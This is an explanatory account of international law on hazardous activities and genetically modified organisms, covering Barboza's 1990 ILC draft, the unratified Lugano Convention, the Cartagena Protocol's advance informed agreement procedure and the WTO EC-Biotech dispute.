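The smallpox rules name one virus, so the scientists who made its relative horsepox did not need WHO's permission. A general description of dangerous activities could avoid gaps like that. Around 1990, lawyers at the Council of Europe and the UN's International Law Commission each tried to write one, and the Commission borrowed heavily from the Council. The European text became the Lugano Convention, a treaty on liability that has never entered into force. The UN text became the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, which have no list of dangerous activities or substances because the Commission decided against one.

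### Barboza borrows a European draft

The Council of Europe is an organization of European states, separate from the European Union (EU). By September 1989 its experts had drafted rules on compensation for environmental damage. After rejecting a list of dangerous activities, they listed dangerous substances, such as explosives and poisons. The rules would cover any business that produced, stored, handled or discharged these substances. Listing a flammable solvent, for example, would cover both an oil refinery and a paint factory that kept it, whereas listing oil refineries would miss the paint factory.

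The draft also covered technologies that produce hazardous radiation, the release of dangerous genetically altered organisms or micro-organisms, and the running of waste sites.

Barboza (1990), in *Sixth Report on International Liability for Injurious Consequences Arising out of Acts*, copied most of this scheme into the UN text. Julio Barboza, whose name also appears as Barbosa, was then leading the Commission's work on cross-border harm. His draft article 2(a) defined "activities involving risk" as those that:

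- handle, store, produce, transport or unload dangerous substances, or do something similar with them
- use technologies that produce hazardous radiation
- introduce dangerous genetically altered organisms and dangerous micro-organisms into the environment.

Barboza added transport, which the Europeans had left to other treaties, and dropped waste sites because waste was itself a dangerous substance. An altered organism counted as dangerous if someone had changed its genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally and the change created a risk to people, property or the environment. An annex would give examples. Micro-organisms that cause disease or produce toxins could count as dangerous even if unmodified.

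Barboza wanted a list mainly because some government representatives had complained that the words "significant risk" did not tell them in advance which activities would bring duties. A list would also warn operators. Under the earlier drafts, a state had to examine an activity only if the risk was apparent from a simple look at the facts. With a list, a factory owner who bought a listed explosive would know at once that somebody had to check whether an accident could cause harm across the border.

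The check could still show that an activity involving a listed substance was outside the rules. Barboza's example was an explosives factory far from any border, which might endanger its neighbours but not another country. He also did not want the list to be exhaustive, so an unlisted substance with the same effects as a listed one could bring an activity under the rules.

### What the draft would have required

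A state's duties would have resembled those in the 2001 articles: to assess the risk, require a permit, notify and consult. But an affected state could not have brought a claim just because its neighbour had skipped these steps. The firm duty was to negotiate compensation, and it would have arisen only after harm had occurred. Several members of the Commission thought the duties were often weaker than the ones states already had.

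Nobody abroad would have had to approve the activity. Barboza called it "virtually unthinkable" to require prior international approval, in response to a proposal by legal experts advising the World Commission on Environment and Development. The proposal covered activities that cause substantial harm abroad even when they run normally, such as a valuable plant that cannot operate without polluting. The state where the activity took place would have had to negotiate conditions with its neighbour. If they had not agreed within 18 months, either could have taken the dispute to conciliation and then to arbitration or a court.

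Barboza doubted that states would accept having to complete a binding procedure like this before an activity on their own territory could be lawful. He also thought it unrealistic to leave the activity's legal status unsettled while governments talked. He therefore settled for a duty to consult, "while awaiting better times". He based this on his judgment of what governments would tolerate in 1990, and did not argue that international approval would be wrong or unworkable. WHO's later control over smallpox research shows that states can accept such approval, at least when very few of them have anything to lose.

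### The Commission argues about the list

Barboza presented the list to the Commission on 22 June 1990 as "only a very tentative suggestion", according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2179th meeting* (1990). He still opposed a list of activities, which he considered too specific for a general agreement, and offered the list of substances as a compromise. Another member had called a list of activities undesirable and impossible in 1988, according to a United Nations record of that debate.

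The annual report of the International Law Commission (1990) describes a three-way split among members over the list. Some welcomed it as a set of examples that clarified the idea of risk and that the Commission could update. Others would accept only a complete list, because a state that read a few examples would still not know what else the rules covered. The remaining members wanted no list. They argued that an innocent victim should receive compensation whether or not the activity had looked risky beforehand. In their view, risk mattered only for prevention, and a general definition was enough for that.

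Some members also pointed out that the draft would not cover dams. A burst dam can flood the country downstream, but a dam uses no dangerous substance, hazardous radiation or dangerous organism. Barboza maintained that the list was meant only to clarify "significant risk" and would not change the scope of the articles. That is hard to reconcile with his draft, which defined risky activities only by those three categories. An AI training run would also have fallen outside the draft, because it involves none of the three.

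The Commission asked governments for their views on the list and returned to the question several times. In 1995 a working group suggested looking at the lists in the Lugano Convention and two other treaties to get a general idea of the activities in question. According to a United Nations document on the group's work, it did not propose that the Commission adopt those lists or copy their approach.

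By 1998 the draft articles had only a general criterion, which members supported for different reasons. Some objected to any list of activities. Others were open to a list but thought it premature while the form and content of the articles were unsettled. They wanted technical experts to write it at a diplomatic conference that would turn the articles into a treaty. States have not yet agreed to negotiate such a treaty, so this work has not begun.

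The commentary that the International Law Commission prepared in 2001 kept the objections and left out the suggestion that experts might write a list later. It gave three main reasons:

- A list would probably omit activities that belong on it, as Barboza's draft had omitted dams.
- New technology would quickly make it out of date. A list from 1970, for instance, could not have included recombinant DNA, which biologists first reported two years later.
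- The risk usually depends on how, where and for what purpose people carry out an activity. The same bacterium may be harmless in a sealed tank and a problem in a field.

The Commission made an exception to the third reason for certain extremely hazardous activities, such as some nuclear and space activities, but most of these already had their own treaties. It also considered a list unnecessary because the four criteria in article 1 limited the scope of the articles.

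The third reason is weaker against Barboza's proposal than against a list of activities, since he always required an assessment of the particular case. A good amendment procedure would deal with much of the second reason. Omission was the more serious problem, because Barboza's draft defined danger by the materials people use, and some dangerous activities do not depend on any particular material.

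### How the Lugano Convention draws the line

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* was signed in Lugano on 21 June 1993, three years after Barboza borrowed the draft. It deals mainly with who pays after an accident. It applies only to professional activities, including those of public authorities. Article 2 uses a different trigger for each kind of activity.

| Activity | When the Convention covers it |
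|---|---|
| Work with substances in the annex's hazard classes, such as explosive, toxic or carcinogenic | Always, because the Convention treats these substances as a significant risk |
| Work with substances that the annex names | When the work is within any limits the annex sets on quantity, concentration or situation |
| Work with other substances | If their properties constitute a significant risk |
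| Work with genetically modified organisms | If the organism, the modification and the conditions of the work result in a significant risk |
| Work with other micro-organisms | If their properties and the conditions of the work result in a significant risk |
| Burning, treating or recycling waste | If the quantities pose a significant risk |
| Permanent waste dumps | Always |

Work with a modified organism has to meet two conditions. The organism must fit the convention's definition of genetic modification, which is almost the same as the one in the European directives of 1990. The work must also pose a significant risk to people, property or the environment because of the organism's properties, the genetic modification and the conditions of the work. A court would have to consider all three factors. For example, the second condition might not be met by work in a sealed tank with a modified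 bacterium that dies outside the laboratory, but might be met if a hardier bacterium were used on an open field.

The test therefore takes account of the context that the International Law Commission thought a list would miss. It is narrower than the trigger in Directive 90/220, which depended on the technique alone. But the Convention is broader than Barboza's draft, which dealt only with putting organisms into the environment, because it can also cover growing, storing and destroying them.

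The Convention excludes organisms that breeders produce by mutagenesis. It also excludes plants made by fusing cells, if traditional breeding could have produced the same plant. Neither exclusion applies if the breeder started with an organism that was already genetically modified.

The rule that treats certain substances as a significant risk makes a claimant's work much easier, because someone hurt by a chemical that the annex classes as toxic does not have to prove that it was dangerous in general. A claimant harmed by a modified organism must still prove that the organism was dangerous, since the Convention has no annex of dangerous organisms. The articles do not say how large a risk must be to count as significant, so judges in different countries could reach different answers about the same modified crop.

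To keep the list of substances current, the drafters also had the annex refer to European Community directives. When the Community amended an annex to one of these directives, the Council of Europe would inform the parties to the Convention. The change would take effect for them 18 months later unless more than a third objected, although any party could first ask for a committee of the parties to examine it. This largely solves the problem of outdated lists, as long as another institution keeps doing the scientific work.

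### What the operator would owe

The Convention makes the operator, meaning whoever controls the dangerous activity, strictly liable for the damage it causes. Besides injury and property damage, this includes the cost of restoring the environment and of reasonable steps to limit the damage after an incident. Under article 8 the operator escapes liability by proving that the damage:

- resulted from war, civil war or an exceptional and irresistible natural event
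- resulted from a third party's deliberate attempt to cause damage, despite appropriate safety measures
- was a necessary result of obeying a specific order from a public authority
- came from pollution at a level that is tolerable in local circumstances
- came from a lawful activity in the victim's own interest, if it was reasonable to expose the victim to the risk.

This list does not include ignorance of the danger. A state could add that defence by making a formal reservation when it joined. Its courts could then excuse an operator who proved that nobody could have discovered the danger with the scientific knowledge of the time. Without that reservation, a company that introduces a new technology pays for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The International Law Commission's articles, by contrast, do not cover unforeseeable harm.

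The victim still has to show that the activity caused the damage. Article 10 helps a little by requiring the court to take "due account of the increased danger" that comes with a dangerous activity, but it does not reverse the burden of proof or specify how much weight the danger should have. Article 12 requires governments to make operators carry insurance or another financial guarantee "where appropriate", but each government sets the type and the limit.

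### One field trial under the Convention

Suppose the Convention were in force in two neighbouring countries. A company inserts a gene for weedkiller tolerance into oilseed rape and grows a trial crop 300 metres from the border. Pollen carries the gene to wild relatives, and two years later a farmer on the other side finds weeds that her usual weedkiller no longer kills. She spends $40,000 clearing them. Some of her customers hear about the trial and cancel orders worth $60,000.

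She first has to show that the trial was a dangerous activity. The company used a technique that the Convention covers, so the dispute would be about whether the trial posed a significant risk. She could argue that oilseed rape crosses easily with its relatives, that the new gene helps weeds survive spraying, and that the company planted in the open without a barrier to pollen. If the company had grown the same plants in a sealed greenhouse, she would probably lose on the last point.

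She does not need to prove that the company was careless. Its planting permit would probably not protect it, because a permit allows a trial but does not require one. If another grower nearby had used the same gene, she would need evidence that the pollen came from this trial. She could ask a court to make the company disclose details of its organism. The court would also have to take into account that the trial had increased the danger.

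The $40,000 is the stronger part of her claim, because the Convention covers only damage that results from the organism's hazardous properties, and the company could argue that the cancelled orders resulted from her customers' preferences. She could sue in her own country, and the courts in the company's country would normally have to recognize the judgment. She would have to sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage and who was responsible, and in any case within 30 years of the end of the incident.

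If the pollen had come from the other company's oilseed rape, which has the same trait but came from chemical mutation, she would have no claim under the Convention, even if the weeds and costs were the same. She might still have a claim under her country's ordinary law.

The Convention would not have stopped either company from planting, because it does not require a permit or a risk assessment. An environmental association could ask a court to prohibit a dangerous activity, but only one that was already unlawful and posed a grave threat to the environment. The drafters relied mostly on the prospect of a large bill to make operators careful. That works less well when the possible damage far exceeds the operator's assets and insurance.

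### Why it never took effect

The Convention needed only three ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from members of the Council of Europe. It had not entered into force by May 2001, almost eight years after it opened for signature, and it still has not.

In 2001 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) was considering its own liability treaty for water pollution and industrial accidents, so it asked governments why they had not joined the Lugano Convention. It published 11 replies in *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001). One came from Greece, which had signed the Convention but not ratified it and so was not bound.

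Many of the governments were waiting for the European Union. Austria started preparing to ratify in 1994 and drafted a law to match, but put both aside until the EU settled its position. Greece was waiting for an EU directive on environmental liability, and Spain for a common position among EU members. Norway, which is not a member, also decided to wait, partly because it did not know what Denmark and Sweden would do. In February 2000, the European Commission decided against joining the Convention and chose to prepare its own directive.

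Governments also objected to the Convention's contents. The United Kingdom took part in the negotiations but abstained from the vote on the final text. It complained that the definition of environmental damage was vague, extended to landscape and heritage, and did not exclude insignificant damage. Spain considered the Convention too broad, and Azerbaijan found some of its definitions too vague. Sweden was wary of compensation for harm to the environment itself and preferred its own compulsory insurance scheme to a 30-year limit on claims. Norwegian insurers had warned that the required cover would be hard to obtain.

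Other obstacles were more local. Switzerland would have had to amend several laws. Turkey gave only its own citizens the right to environmental information, which the Convention grants to everyone. Croatia blamed the Council of Europe for doing too little to promote the treaty.

The replies suggest that Barboza was too optimistic about lists. He had expected a list of substances to reassure states by showing them where their obligations ended. The Lugano Convention had such a list, but the United Kingdom still found the terms "dangerous substance" and "dangerous activity" imprecise. It also worried that the list would bring in a great many ordinary businesses, because so many kinds of work use chemicals with official hazard labels. There were only eleven replies, however, with none from France or Germany, and a government that did not want to say no could have used waiting for the EU as an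 excuse.

The British reply mentioned an alternative used in most of Britain's own liability rules, which focused on the damage and applied to anyone who caused it, whatever the activity. A law of that kind avoids the argument about which activities are dangerous, but it is less useful before the damage happens, when a government might want to know who is taking the risk.

The 11 governments hardly mentioned modified organisms. Greece noted that the Convention went further than Greek law on them, but none gave them as a reason for staying out. The Convention's rules on modified organisms failed along with the rest of the treaty, mainly because of disputes about environmental damage in general and uncertainty about what the EU would do. Governments later negotiated a separate liability protocol for modified organisms.

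## 1992 to 2003: the Cartagena Protocol requires consent before import

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety lets a country refuse modified seed before anyone plants it there, whereas the Lugano Convention would have made a company pay after its modified crop caused damage in another country. Governments adopted the Protocol in January 2000, and it took effect on 11 September 2003. An importing country can demand information and time to decide without first showing that an organism is dangerous. The exporter's duties depend on how the organism was made, where it is going and how the buyer will use it.

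### A promise to consider a protocol

The Protocol grew out of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which governments adopted in May 1992 to conserve the variety of living things. According to an explanatory guide by IUCN, an international conservation union, some negotiators wanted that convention to require a further treaty on modified organisms but had to settle for Article 19(3). This article obliges the parties only to consider whether they need a protocol on the safety of these organisms, and what form it should take.

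The article did name one procedure to consider, advance informed agreement, under which an exporter needs the importing country's consent. Rafe Pomerance, who directed US policy on the talks at the State Department until 1999, judged in *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000) that the wording made negotiations virtually certain.

Experts met in Cairo and Madrid in 1995, and most delegations in Madrid favoured a protocol. They agreed that it should include risk assessment and advance informed agreement, but not on whether it should cover liability or social and economic effects. That November the convention's parties met in Jakarta and set up a working group to write a draft. They told it to:

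- concentrate on organisms that cross borders, and only on those made with modern biotechnology
- take the precautionary approach into account
- keep unnecessary harm to biotechnology research to a minimum
- avoid narrowing the protocol just because many countries had no biosafety laws of their own
- try to finish in 1998.

The United States thought negotiating the protocol was unwise. It had not joined the 1992 convention, mainly because of resistance in Congress, so it could attend only as an observer. But it was the world's largest exporter of modified organisms, and the other governments let it into the informal talks where they did much of the bargaining.

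The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. Falkner (2000), in *Regulating biotech trade*, cites an estimate that farmers grew modified crops on 1.7 million hectares in 1996 and on 39.9 million in 1999. During the negotiations, a plan to help poorer countries control imports turned into a dispute between the United States and the European Union (EU) over farm exports. After the fifth meeting, 13 of the draft's 40 articles were still entirely in square brackets, which mark text that governments have not agreed on.

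### The talks collapse at Cartagena

Delegates from 138 governments came to Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 for what they expected to be the last round of negotiations. The working group's Danish chair, Veit Koester, replaced the draft, which still contained disputed text, with his own compromise, but over 50 countries expressed reservations about it. Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, then tried to reach a deal with a small group of negotiators representing the main blocs.

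The Miami Group consisted of six big farm exporters: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. They would accept a consent rule for organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seeds or live fish, but not for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing. They argued that such grain posed little threat to wild species and that the trade was too large for a consent procedure. They also wanted to preserve the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which a country needs scientific grounds to restrict food imports.

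Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which wanted consent for every living modified organism because a farmer might plant grain sold as food, and any organism could escape in transit. The group also wanted rules on liability, and many of its members wanted the protocol to cover products made from modified organisms, even if they contained nothing alive.

Mad cow disease and other food scandals had alarmed the public in the EU, which put pressure on its governments. They wanted a precaution clause and clear identification of modified grain, but could accept a separate procedure for food. Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland formed the Compromise Group in the last days at Cartagena to find wording the others could accept. Its members supported a broad scope and the precautionary principle, but disagreed among themselves about the WTO.

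The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–23 February 1999* (1999) describes a package that the EU offered on the last night. Under it, the parties would decide at their first meeting how the consent rule should apply to grain for food and feed. The package removed an article that protected states' rights under earlier agreements, such as those of the WTO, and a paragraph that let a country prohibit an import without full scientific certainty. Most countries supported the package, but the Miami Group refused it and the talks stopped in the early hours of 24 February. Pomerance defended the refusal by arguing that having no agreement was better than having a bad one.

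The negotiators at Cartagena in 1999 argued mostly about grain. The EU was ready to give up the precaution clause, which later became the best-known part of the Protocol.

### The bargain in Montreal

Mayr held informal meetings over the following year, with two speakers for each bloc at a round table. He drew coloured stuffed animals from a bag to decide who spoke first. The failure of the WTO's Seattle conference in late 1999, amid large protests, also helped. Cosbey and Burgiel (2000), in *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, thought that governments did not want to be seen blocking an environmental treaty for the sake of trade so soon afterwards. Supporters of a strong protocol also had reason to settle, because Canada, Japan and the United States had wanted the WTO itself to take up biotechnology.

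The conference resumed in Montreal on 24 January 2000. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000) records that the last dispute was about how exporters should label grain shipments. Each side could interpret the compromise on precaution in its own way, but sorting and documenting grain would bring immediate costs. Delegates agreed that shipping papers would state that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms, and postponed the details. They adopted the Protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January.

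| Group | What it obtained | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | No consent procedure for food and feed grain; a statement that the Protocol does not change existing rights | Its opposition to precaution clauses in the main articles; a firm guarantee that WTO rules come first |
| Like-Minded Group | Consent for seeds and other organisms meant for release; permission to consider some social and economic effects | Consent for all modified organisms; coverage of most human medicines; liability rules in the Protocol itself |
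| European Union | Precaution clauses in the main articles | Immediate, detailed identification of modified grain; its wish to leave out any clause protecting WTO rights |
| Compromise Group | Precaution clauses and a text that all the blocs accepted | Part of the broad scope it had supported, since most human medicines are exempt |

The preamble states that the Protocol does not change parties' rights and obligations under existing international agreements, then adds that this statement is not meant to subordinate the Protocol to other agreements. Cosbey and Burgiel said this postponed the conflict. The parties also promised to start work on liability at their first meeting and to try to finish within four years.

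The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature* (2000) reported that the EU had achieved all its main objectives. Lim's *The core issues in the Biosafety Protocol* reports that an African minister was less satisfied and quoted the Ugandan saying "If you are destined to die, and you become lame, you are lucky". The Like-Minded Group probably made the largest concession, because it gave way on grain for food, feed and processing, which accounted for the vast majority of the trade.

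The Protocol was set to take effect 90 days after its 50th ratification. That ratification came in June 2003, so the Protocol took effect in September.

### Which organisms count

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) defines a living modified organism (LMO) as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. A living organism is anything biological that can transfer or copy genetic material, including viruses and sterile plants. A modified soybean is therefore covered, but the oil pressed from it is not.

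The protocol defines modern biotechnology as either work on DNA or RNA outside a living organism, including recombinant DNA, or the fusion of cells from organisms in different taxonomic families. Either technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, and must not be one that traditional breeders use. Whether the protocol covers an organism therefore depends on the technique used to make it, as in the European directives of 1990, so the protocol would not cover the mutant oilseed rape described earlier either.

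Falkner explains that the negotiators avoided the more familiar term "genetically modified organism" to defuse an argument over whether traditional breeding could be dangerous too. The 1992 convention referred to organisms resulting from biotechnology, and the parties narrowed this wording in Jakarta.

The consent procedure applies to the first shipment of an LMO from one party to another for release into the environment. John Herity, the Canadian who chaired the talks on scope, noted an agreement before the final week that article 4, which sets the Protocol's scope, would include all LMOs, although its phrase "may have adverse effects" on biological diversity could be read as a test of danger. Under article 7(4), the parties can exempt an organism by jointly deciding that it is unlikely to do harm. Until they do, the exporter has to notify the importing country even if there is no evidence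 that the organism is harmful.

This is the reverse of the Lugano Convention, under which the victim would have had to convince a court that work with a modified organism posed a significant risk. The Cartagena rule is much easier to apply, because a customs officer or seed company needs to know only a few facts. It also covers harmless organisms and leaves the importing country to identify them.

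### From notification to decision

The exporting country must notify the importing country's authority in writing or require the exporter to do so. Annex I lists 15 items for the notification, including the technique used, the organism's new characteristics, its intended use, the quantity and an existing risk assessment. If the exporting country has banned the organism, the notification must explain why. Article 8 also requires the exporting country to legally oblige exporters to provide accurate information, so an exporter who gives false information should face a penalty at home.

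The importing authority has 90 days to acknowledge the notification. It must state whether the notification looks complete and whether it will follow the Protocol's procedure or its own law, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Some delegates had wanted a 30-day limit, and others a "reasonable period of time".

Within the same 90 days the authority tells the exporter whether to wait for written consent. If consent is necessary, article 10 gives the authority 270 days from the date it received the notification to do one of four things:

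- approve the import, with or without conditions
- prohibit it
- ask for more information, which stops the clock until the exporter supplies it
- extend the deadline by a defined period.

The authority must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally. It can extend the 270-day deadline for its decision, and the Protocol sets no maximum for the extension.

If the authority misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent. Negotiators at Cartagena removed wording that would have let an exporter go ahead when no answer came in time. Many developing countries had feared that an unwanted organism might get in through a clerical error. The one exception is that the importing country can choose to tell the exporter at the start that the shipment may go ahead after at least 90 days without further written consent.

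### One shipment of maize seed

Suppose a company wants to sell farmers in another country 20 tonnes of maize seed that it has genetically modified to resist insects. Nobody has sent this maize there before. Both countries are parties to the Protocol, and the importing country decides to use the Protocol's own procedure.

| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2004 | The authority receives the company's notification | Article 8 |
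| By 30 May 2004 | The authority acknowledges it and tells the company to wait for written consent | Articles 9 and 10: 90 days |
| 1 July 2004 | The authority asks how far the pollen travels, and the clock stops | Article 10 |
| 30 August 2004 | The company sends the data, and the clock restarts | Article 10 |
| By 25 January 2005 | The authority allows planting at least 500 metres from local maize varieties | Article 10: 270 days plus the 60-day pause |
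| 1 June 2005 | The company sends new trial results and asks for a shorter distance | Article 12 |
| By 30 August 2005 | The authority replies and gives its reasons | Article 12: 90 days |
| 3 April 2006 | The authority withdraws its approval, after researchers find that the inserted gene is spreading in local maize and may harm it | Article 12 |
| By 3 May 2006 | The authority gives its reasons to the company and to the Protocol's online information centre | Article 12: 30 days |

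Without the question about pollen, the authority would have had to decide by 26 November 2004. If it had never replied, the company would still have had no right to ship the seed. The company could have complained to its own government, but the Protocol has no procedure that turns a missed deadline into an approval.

The company does not have to repeat this for its next 20 tonnes, because the procedure applies only to the first shipment. The January decision must explain how it applies to later imports of the same maize. The authority can still require another risk assessment for them.

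Article 12 lets the authority change its decision at any time, but only in light of new scientific information about possible harm. The company can ask for a review if a change in circumstances might affect the risk assessment, or if new scientific or technical information is available. The authority must respond to the request but doesn't have to change its decision.

### Deciding without certainty

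Article 10 requires the authority in the example to base its decision on a risk assessment, which article 15 says must be scientifically sound. The authority therefore cannot refuse the maize just because it dislikes modified crops. It may carry out the assessment itself or require the company to do so, and it may make the company pay for it.

Annex III describes the steps of a risk assessment. For the maize, an assessor would first identify what is new about the plant, such as the insect toxin it produces. She would then estimate how likely the toxin is to harm insects that farmers do not want to kill, how serious that harm would be, and how large the overall risk is. Finally, she would advise whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. She must compare the plant with unmodified maize and consider where it will grow, because the risks may differ in a country where maize has wild relatives.

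She may well find that nobody has studied the local insects. Annex III warns against treating a lack of knowledge as proof of any particular level of risk, or of no risk. She can ask for more research or suggest that the authority monitor the first fields. Under Article 10(6), a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" the importing Party from taking a decision, as appropriate, to avoid or reduce that harm.

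This clause is broader than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration because it covers "potential adverse effects" that need not be serious or irreversible, and it does not mention cost. The Miami Group had argued that references to precaution in the preamble, the objective and the annex on risk assessment were enough. The EU and the other blocs insisted on a clause in the article that governs decisions.

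The drafters disagreed about what the Protocol meant. Pomerance pointed to its requirement for a scientific risk assessment and concluded that they had not meant to allow decisions contrary to WTO obligations. The European Commission described the whole Protocol as based on the precautionary principle. Both readings have some support in the text. An importing country must assess the risk, but the Protocol does not specify how much evidence of harm it needs to refuse an import. Cosbey and Burgiel expected disputes over this to reach the WTO, whose rules on food and plant safety restrict governments more tightly.

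### What escapes the consent procedure

The same maize can need consent on one ship and not on another.

| Shipment | Does the importing country have to consent under the Protocol? |
|---|---|
| Seed for farmers' fields | Yes, before the first shipment |
| Seed for a sealed greenhouse that meets the importing country's standards | No, because this is contained use (article 6) |
| Seed passing through a port on its way to a third country | No for the country of transit (article 6) |
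| Kernels for animal feed | No, because a separate procedure applies (articles 7 and 11) |
| Seed of a variety that the parties have jointly found unlikely to do harm | No (article 7(4)) |

A country may regulate the first three exempt cases under its own law. It can set standards for greenhouses, control what passes through its ports and decide whether to admit feed. But the Protocol does not require the exporter to notify the country and wait for its consent. An importing country can also waive the procedure in advance for organisms it is willing to accept.

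Under Article 5, the Protocol does not apply at all to the movement of LMOs that are medicines for people, if another international agreement or organization deals with them. A live modified vaccine for children would normally be exempt, but one for cattle would not. During the talks, some delegates worried about gene therapy and similar treatments, for which no other international standards existed.

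The exemption for grain matters most. Article 11 covers modified crops that traders might export as food, feed or raw material for processing. A government that approves such a crop for use at home must post information about it within 15 days on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's online information centre. Other governments then decide under their own laws whether to let it in, and the exporter does not have to contact each of them beforehand. Cosbey and Burgiel noted that this moves the first responsibility from the exporter to the importing country, which has to watch the website and have rules ready.

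A developing country without such rules can announce that it will decide within 270 days, on the basis of a risk assessment. Article 11 contains the same precaution clause as article 10, but its rule on missed deadlines is weaker, because a country's failure to reply means neither consent nor refusal. An exporter would have to check the country's other laws to find out whether it could ship the grain.

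The Protocol distinguishes seed from feed by how people intend to use the kernels. This made the procedure workable for exporters, who could not easily have traced every cargo of mixed grain. But kernels sold as feed can grow just as well as those sold as seed, and the Like-Minded Group had good reason to think that some farmers would plant them. Declaring on the shipping papers that the cargo is not meant for release does little to prevent this.

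According to Falkner, environmentalists also worried that companies might soon develop medical organisms with risks like those of modified crops, and that some commercial "contained use" was not well contained. The parties can address only some of these concerns without amending the treaty. Article 7(4), for instance, lets them add exemptions but not remove those already in the text.

### Special rules without evidence of harm

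The United States had questioned the need for a protocol before the negotiations began. It argued that ten years of experience had given no reason to believe that modified organisms significantly threatened the environment. Pomerance asked why governments that wanted to protect biodiversity did not start with invasive species, which were already causing severe damage. Another objection is that special rules can stigmatize a technology. If only one kind of seed needs a foreign government's consent, buyers may conclude that it is dangerous, even though nobody has shown that it is.

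Some evidence supports this. Third World Network, speaking in Montreal for most of the campaign groups, welcomed the Protocol as the first international legal instrument to recognize the distinct nature of LMOs. Cosbey and Burgiel expected exporters to receive lower prices for grain they marked as "may contain" LMOs. But European shoppers had turned against modified food before the Protocol existed. Pomerance admitted that the market was "speaking louder than any rules-based approach", and hoped sharing information would eventually persuade even Europeans that the products were safe. Some businesses also hoped the treaty would make the trade look legitimate.

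The American evidence was also less complete than it sounded, because most of the ten years passed before farmers grew modified crops on a large scale. Good results in one country also may not hold in another where the crop grows beside its wild relatives.

Developing countries' case for requiring consent did not depend on the organisms being dangerous. Most countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America lacked the scientists or regulators to assess them, as Falkner explains, and some feared being used as testing grounds. Without that expertise, a ministry cannot tell a harmless seed from a harmful one. The consent procedure makes the exporter provide the information, lets the ministry charge for the assessment, and keeps the seed out while the ministry decides.

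The Miami Group answered that governments could already control imports under their own laws. That was true, but a right to refuse is of little use to a ministry that does not know a shipment is coming. The group argued more convincingly that a treaty could do little about porous borders, since seed smugglers would not send notifications. It also warned that developing countries might one day export modified crops themselves and find the exporter's duties a burden.

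The Protocol did less to give importing countries the expertise they lacked. Richer countries agreed to cooperate on training and technology, but did not commit a specific sum of money and left most of the arrangements to later meetings. A country without its own specialists could make the exporter write the risk assessment, but would then rely on the company with the most to gain from approval. It could also leave the notification unanswered, which would keep the seed out without anyone assessing it.

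## 2003 to 2026: how the biosafety rules have worked

Most governments have joined the Cartagena Protocol, but few of the big exporters of modified crops have. It had 173 parties in early 2026, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework* (2026). Only one of the six exporters in the Miami Group, Uruguay, has joined. The United States could not join the Protocol without also joining the 1992 biodiversity convention.

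ISAAA, an organization that promotes genetically modified crops, counted 190 million hectares of them worldwide in 2019. The United States, Argentina and Canada, which are not parties to the Cartagena Protocol, had about 57% of that area. Brazil, the second-largest grower, is a party and had another 28%.

An American company that sells maize seed to Kenya still has to obey Kenyan law, so Kenyan officials can demand data and refuse the seed. But the Protocol cannot require the US government to make the company notify Kenya, or to penalize the company for false information. The Miami Group considered import laws sufficient, and these duties on the exporting side were much of what the Protocol added to them.

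### How much countries use the consent rule

According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties noted in 2022 that almost all of them had permanent biosafety staff. They have been slower to pass laws. In 2016, 13 years after the Protocol took effect, only about half of them had fully put in place the legal and administrative measures it requires. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that 129 parties met the February 2026 deadline for their latest national reports, leaving 44 that did not.

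It is harder to find out what the staff and laws have achieved. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists 48 indicators for the latest official review, including the share of parties with qualified staff and the share of published decisions that come with a risk assessment. None counts the imports that countries approved or refused under advance informed agreement. The Biosafety Clearing-House publishes individual decisions, but it groups those made under the Protocol's procedure with those made under national law, so a simple count would exaggerate how often countries use the procedure. They probably use it rarely, because it has wide exemptions and importing countries can follow their own law instead.

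Countries have refused modified crops. Zambia turned down American maize offered as food aid during a shortage in 2002, before the Protocol took effect. This supports the Miami Group's argument that governments could already refuse such crops.

In November 2012 Kenya's cabinet banned all imports of genetically modified food after a French study reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. Kenya was a party to the Cartagena Protocol and had its own biosafety law and authority, so it could have assessed organisms one at a time instead of banning the whole class. The journal that published the study retracted it a year later, but the government kept the ban until October 2022.

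The parties have also not used their power to shrink the class. Article 7(4) lets them exempt organisms that are unlikely to do harm, but they exempted none at their first eleven meetings, up to November 2024. They normally decide by consensus, so one government with doubts can block an exemption. The exporting countries with the most to gain from exemptions are mostly not parties to the Protocol, so they have no vote.

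### The trade case against Europe

The European Union (EU) stopped approving new modified crops after October 1998, although companies kept applying. In June 1999 five of its governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified products. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003.

In the case, known as EC-Biotech, they challenged the general halt, the delays to particular products, and bans by six member states on crops that the EU had already approved. They relied mainly on the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement allows a government to require approval before a product goes on sale, but the government must finish the procedure without "undue delay".

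In September 2006, the WTO panel found that the EU had operated a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 without formally adopting one, and that this had caused undue delay. It also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products it examined individually. The EU argued that the science was still developing and that caution took time. The panel accepted that governments could be cautious, but it said uncertainty by itself did not justify putting off a decision, because a government in doubt can refuse a product or approve it with conditions. The panel also ruled against the six national bans because the governments had not based them on a proper risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops.

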